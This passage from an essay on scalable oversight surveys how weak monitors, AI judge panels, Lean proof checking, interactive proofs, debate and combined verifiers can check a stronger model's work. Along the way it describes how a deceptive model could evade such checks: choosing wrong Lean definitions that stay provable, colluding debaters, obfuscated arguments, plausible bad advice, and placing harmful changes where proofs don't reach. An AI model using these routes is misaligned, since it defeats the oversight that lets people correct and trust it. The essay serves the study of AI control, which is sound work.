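where T is 0 if leaks and ordinary answers look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. (Accuracy here is the average of the shares of leaks and of ordinary answers that the monitor judges correctly, so guessing scores 50%.) The limit applies to a superintelligent monitor as much as to a weak one, and to any number of monitors reading the same conversation.

At the other extreme, some leaks were obvious, such as an assistant giving a blood type as someone's delivery address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the nine models caught only 60.9% on average. More capable models were not clearly better at this, although a sample of nine models is only enough to detect a large advantage. Telling the models to check whether the answer was the right kind of information raised the average catch rate from 58.9% to 83.8%.

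Xu tested models no newer than Claude Sonnet 4, and current models may catch more without being told exactly what to look for. Still, the experiment suggests that the capability gap doesn't explain every missed leak. A company might catch more leaks by giving its weak monitors specific instructions than by buying stronger monitors or adding more.

### Varying the number and the gap

Few experiments with weak overseers have varied the number of overseers. Carro and colleagues did, comparing panels of three and seven AI judges.

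| How the panel decided | Accuracy with three judges | Accuracy with seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion among copies of one model | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion among different models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. This is only limited evidence against adding judges, because the design of the experiment made it hard for larger panels to do well. Carro and colleagues gave some judges on each panel a true belief about the topic and the others a false one, and in half of the panels the judges with the false belief outnumbered the others by one. Judges mostly kept the belief they started with, so a majority vote would be right about half the time regardless of the panel's size.

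The experiment does show how a shared false belief can lead a panel to the wrong answer. When the judges were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave in more often than those in an incorrect minority. When the judges were different models, the opposite happened, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used one to ten copies of GPT-5.4 mini to oversee the stronger GPT-5.4 on programming tasks. The monitors scored several proposed solutions, some deliberately harmful, and a program chose one. The program gave the monitors' concerns more weight after each harmful choice and less after each safe one, so that the share of harmful choices would settle near a preset target. With a target of 5%, the actual share was 7.1% with one monitor, 5.3% with five and 4.7% with ten.

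The program adjusts its caution to approach the target however many monitors it has, so the figures mainly show how close it came to the target. They don't show that ten monitors noticed much more than one did. The method also relies on learning afterwards whether each choice was harmful, which would be too late for the kind of harm that containment is meant to prevent.

Oversight also reduced the number of tasks solved. In the main experiment, ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with a target of 5%. The program met the target exactly, letting through 15 harmful changes in 300 tasks, but it solved 14.3% of the tasks. It would have solved 29% without oversight, and 12% by always choosing the least thorough solution, which was never harmful. Oversight therefore preserved only about 14% of the benefit of the more thorough solutions.

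Overman and Bayati varied the number of monitors at a single capability gap, while Engels and colleagues varied the gap with a fixed number of overseers. No published study seems to vary both. Such a study could rate groups of different sizes in one of the four games and measure how many Elo points each doubling of the group adds. If each doubling added 100 points, offsetting a 400-point gap would take 16 monitors, but at 50 points per doubling it would take 256. If the monitors' errors are correlated, each doubling will add less than the last, so there may be gaps that no number of monitors can close.

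## When can a weak checker judge the work of a stronger model?

A weak monitor can judge some of a strong model's work perfectly, however wide the capability gap, because that work is much easier to check than to do. For example, a program that tries each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to find that 83 is a factor of 8,051, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, with computing work that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the answer in a tiny fraction of a second.

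A pocket calculator with enough digits could therefore check a superintelligent model's factors, and twenty calculators would do no better than one. But someone has to choose the right check, because a checker that only multiplies would also accept 1 × 8,051 as a factorization of 8,051, which is useless.

Many questions have no known short method for checking an answer. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm that a move is legal, but confirming that it is the best move may be as hard as finding it. Similarly, a reviewer can often confirm a flaw in a program once someone points to it, but confirming that the program has no flaws is much harder.

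### Proofs that nobody has read

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a simple program can check each one. If the proof has already established "P" and "if P, then Q", the next line may state Q, and the program only has to check that the three lines fit this pattern. The check doesn't depend on what P means or why Q is useful. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking it. If there were ten possible steps at each point, a 100-step proof would be one of 10^100 possible sequences, but checking it would take only 100 steps.

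Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking formal proofs, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Twelve human referees spent years checking Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, and could only report that they were 99% certain it was correct. Writing a formal version of the proof took about 20 work-years.

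Only a small part of Lean, the kernel, has to be trustworthy. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including any code an AI model writes, as "untrusted search". The kernel can also be fast. More than 700 people have worked on Lean's main library since 2017, and it has nearly 300,000 theorems. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a new checker verifies the whole library in about 100 seconds.

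In November 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about how many edges you have to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six sides and three dimensions, three edges are always enough. The original conjecture was that the number of sides minus the number of dimensions is always enough, and Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. The polynomial version allowed far longer paths, as long as some polynomial in those two numbers limited their length. OpenAI's proof gives a family of shapes for which no polynomial is enough.

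Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, places the disproof of the conjecture among major AI-driven advances in all areas of mathematics. An open online collaboration that Kalai ran in 2010 had failed to settle the question. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts believes the result because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. The smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI model, which is far too many for anyone to check the result by counting edges.

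A checker can accept a proof this way without understanding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomes the formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared that same month, but expects that humans will find it arduous to understand. This is good for containment, because a company can safely rely on a result whose proof none of its staff or monitors can follow, as long as it knows exactly what the result states.

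### What the Yang–Mills experts had to judge

OpenAI announced another computer-checked proof in October 2026. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five physicists spent the next month examining it, even though Lean had already accepted every step.

Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of public statements, that the committee was checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem it proves is the one OpenAI announced. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger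 tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on, which Lean doesn't check either.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, shows how easy it is to misstate a theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean doesn't exclude zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly safe, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both above 3 and below 3, the statement would be true only because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

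Mismatches between a paper and its Lean code are common enough to matter. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed it did. The checks were still useful, since the three papers OpenAI later retracted over a sign error all lacked Lean code.

Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, because a random slip would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence against honest mistakes but much weaker evidence against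 deliberate deception, since a model could choose wrong definitions that leave the theorem provable.

A company can avoid much of this problem by writing the statement itself and having the strong model supply only the proof. A tool on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, takes a fixed statement and a list of permitted axioms, then checks whether a submitted proof establishes that statement using only those axioms.

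Even then, the check covers only the formal proof, not the model's explanation of it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but a manager who reads the written version may be reading an argument that nobody has checked.

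### Questioning a stronger prover

Sometimes a weak checker can learn more by asking questions than by reading a finished proof. Suppose you can't tell red from green, and someone claims that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. You hold one in each hand, put them behind your back, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then you show them again and ask whether you swapped them. Someone who can see the difference will always know, while someone who is bluffing will be right half the time and has only about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

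Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, an idea that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. Repetition works because the coin tosses are secret and independent, so each one gives a new chance of exposing a false claim, however clever the prover is. Twenty copies of one monitor don't give the same assurance, because they might all miss the same thing.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs let a verifier with modest computing power check the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory. This holds even if settling the question would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is which player has a winning position in Hex, the board game from Jones's experiments. The verifier doesn't have to play Hex well, but the prover may need an impossible amount of computing power.

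These proofs also require a question with a precise mathematical definition. "Is this change good for the company?" doesn't have one, so AI researchers have looked for versions of these proofs that allow a person's judgment to be part of the question.

### What debate can guarantee

A spectator who knows only the rules of Hex can tell which side had a winning position by watching two perfect players finish the game. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI models could similarly argue about a hard question until their dispute comes down to a point that a person can judge. The paper's theoretical result assumed perfect play, which could require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of work.

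Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that requirement for some questions in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They consider questions that can be answered by a long but feasible procedure in which some steps require human judgment. For example, the procedure might be to go through 10,000 customer complaints, have a person decide whether each one is about safety, and count those that are. One debater carries out the whole procedure and writes down the result of every step. The other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

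A judge who can't read such a long record can still find the disputed step. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. The judge asks both for the intermediate result after 500,000 steps. If they agree, the dispute is about the second half; otherwise, it is about the first. Repeating this 20 times narrows the dispute to a single step.

The paper proves that the number of human judgments needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the procedure. The honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the procedure, even against an opponent with exponentially more. The method is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater.

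This is probably the strongest theoretical case for a weak judge, but its assumptions are demanding. The procedure has to exist, and the honest debater has to be able to carry it out. The judge has to be right about the single step. If people's judgments are partly random, small errors in the probability of each judgment must not change the final answer too much. The debaters also have to compete, because two that collude could agree on the same false record.

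Another difficulty arises when debaters break a question into parts that neither can fully work out. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a hundred plausible parts, at least one of them false, and nobody can tell which. The honest debater may be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to point to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

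In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the second debater an easier job. Each round has three steps:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim.

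The rounds continue until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The estimator never has to find the false part. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 parts all being true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. If the parts are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true, so the argument fails to establish it even though every part looks convincing.

An honest debater can provably win this game with computing power comparable to its opponent's, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The example above is unstable. If each part had a 99.9% chance of being true instead of 99%, the conclusion's chance would rise from 37% to 90%, and few people can tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on so many parts all being right, and it isn't known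 how many important truths have one. The theorems also assume idealised judges. The experiments with Gemma and gpt-oss showed that real judges can get worse or stop checking for themselves when they read a debate.

### Combining weak verifiers

Most work has no formal proof or suitable debate to check it, so developers use verifiers that are often wrong. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined about thirty such verifiers in a system called Weaver. Some were language models acting as judges, and others were reward models trained to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model, wrote up to 100 answers to each question in mathematics and reasoning tests. Weaver then chose the answer with the best combined score.

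With verifiers no larger than Llama, the system averaged 87.7%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model with extensive extra training in reasoning, averaged 86.7%, and GPT-4o averaged 69.0%. Weighting the verifiers worked better than a simple average because they differed in accuracy.

Weaver learns most of what it needs about the verifiers from how often they agree, without a large set of correct answers. The basic idea works with three verifiers that each vote "right" or "wrong". Let a be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, so that 90% accuracy gives 0.8 and guessing gives 0. If the verifiers' errors are independent and equally common on right and wrong answers, then for verifiers 1 and 2

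2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = a₁a₂.

The other two pairs give a₁a₃ and a₂a₃, and so

a₁² = (a₁a₂)(a₁a₃)/(a₂a₃).

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁ is 0.8. This means verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for verifier 2 and 70% for verifier 3.

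Shared errors can badly distort this calculation. If verifiers 2 and 3 share enough mistakes to agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, with nothing else changed, the method estimates their accuracy at about 97% and 82%, and that of verifier 1, which is actually the best, at only 75%. This may partly explain why Kohli's panel of nine AI judges gained so little from clever weighting.

Weaver's results are encouraging for the use of many verifiers, but they provide less evidence about a wide capability gap. The verifiers were about as capable as the model whose answers they judged, and those answers weren't written to fool them. Weaver also chose from up to 100 answers, while a monitor often has to accept or reject a single one.

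### What retrying can't fix

The verifier's accuracy limits how well choosing among many answers works. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan analysed this limit in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), using programming problems in which a model keeps writing solutions until one passes a set of tests. A false positive is a wrong solution that passes the tests, which corresponds to a harmful change that a monitor misses.

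Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability c on each try, the tests accept every correct solution, and they also accept a share f of wrong ones. Among the solutions that pass, the share that are correct is

c/(c + (1 − c)f).

The number of tries doesn't appear in the formula. More tries make it more likely that some solution passes, but don't make a passing solution more likely to be right.

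| Chance that the model is right on each try | Passing solutions that are right, if tests accept 5% of wrong ones | If tests accept 20% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 98% |

A model that is right 10% of the time therefore can't match the first attempt of one that is right 90% of the time, however often it tries. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on two standard sets of programming problems, where weaker models also produced more false positives. If a wrong solution does more harm than no solution, stopping after fewer than ten tries can be best.

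Retries are even worse when the model is trying to get harmful work past the monitors, because each new version is another chance for them to miss it.

The mathematical results of 2026 show what repeated attempts can achieve when f is close to zero, though f was still not exactly zero. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs, which their developers have fixed. A third checker shared the kernel's bug because its author had copied that part of the design.

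Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. de Moura replies that a second checker still helps, because the false proof needed two separate bugs to get through. That reply seems right about this case, since an up-to-date copy of the second checker already had the fix for its bug. Still, Paulson's point is a fair warning against assuming that a spare checker will work when needed.

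Lean's developers have since added a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. Anthropic's Claude wrote both under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner, and the official kernel checked the proof. To reduce the remaining risk from faulty compilers, the developers also made a version in another programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians turned to the new checker when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

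A strong model can therefore help build the checker that later judges its work, if a simpler program checks the checker. This can improve monitoring without trusting the strong model or adding weaker ones.

### Where checking stops working

A weak monitor that looks for harm may miss it. A company can instead hold back any change that doesn't come with evidence that it is safe. The strong model then has to produce the evidence, which is the difficult part, and a simple program only has to check it. AI has also made formal evidence much faster to produce. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days to generate, compared with the 20 work-years that people spent on the Kepler conjecture. Checking such evidence is not always quick or easy, since that proof has 13 million lines and, according to the Xena blog, compiling it required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

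The company also has to be able to state what it wants evidence of.

| Strong model's work | Evidence the company could demand | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A faster version of an old program | A proof that both always give the same output | The old program was already unsafe |
| A program that handles customer records | A proof that it sends them only to approved addresses | Someone approved the wrong address |
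| A new design for a website | Tests, and reactions from users | Behaviour that nobody tested |
| Advice on which products to develop | Arguments and forecasts | The advice turns out to be bad years later |

A harmful act can also look exactly like a good one. A proof about the code can't show whether an outside address belongs to the company's backup firm, so someone has to check another source, such as a signed contract.

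Advice is even harder to judge when its effects show up late. A company can't measure its monitors' accuracy until it knows which of their verdicts were right, and by then it may have followed bad advice for years. Until then, the monitors can only judge whether the advice sounds sensible, and a deceptive strong model would try to make bad advice sound sensible.

Suppose proofs can cover 7,000 of a company's 10,000 yearly changes. The same monitoring budget then pays for more than three times as many monitors on each of the other 3,000. But the number of harmful changes may not fall, because a misaligned model can put all of them among the 3,000 that proofs don't cover.
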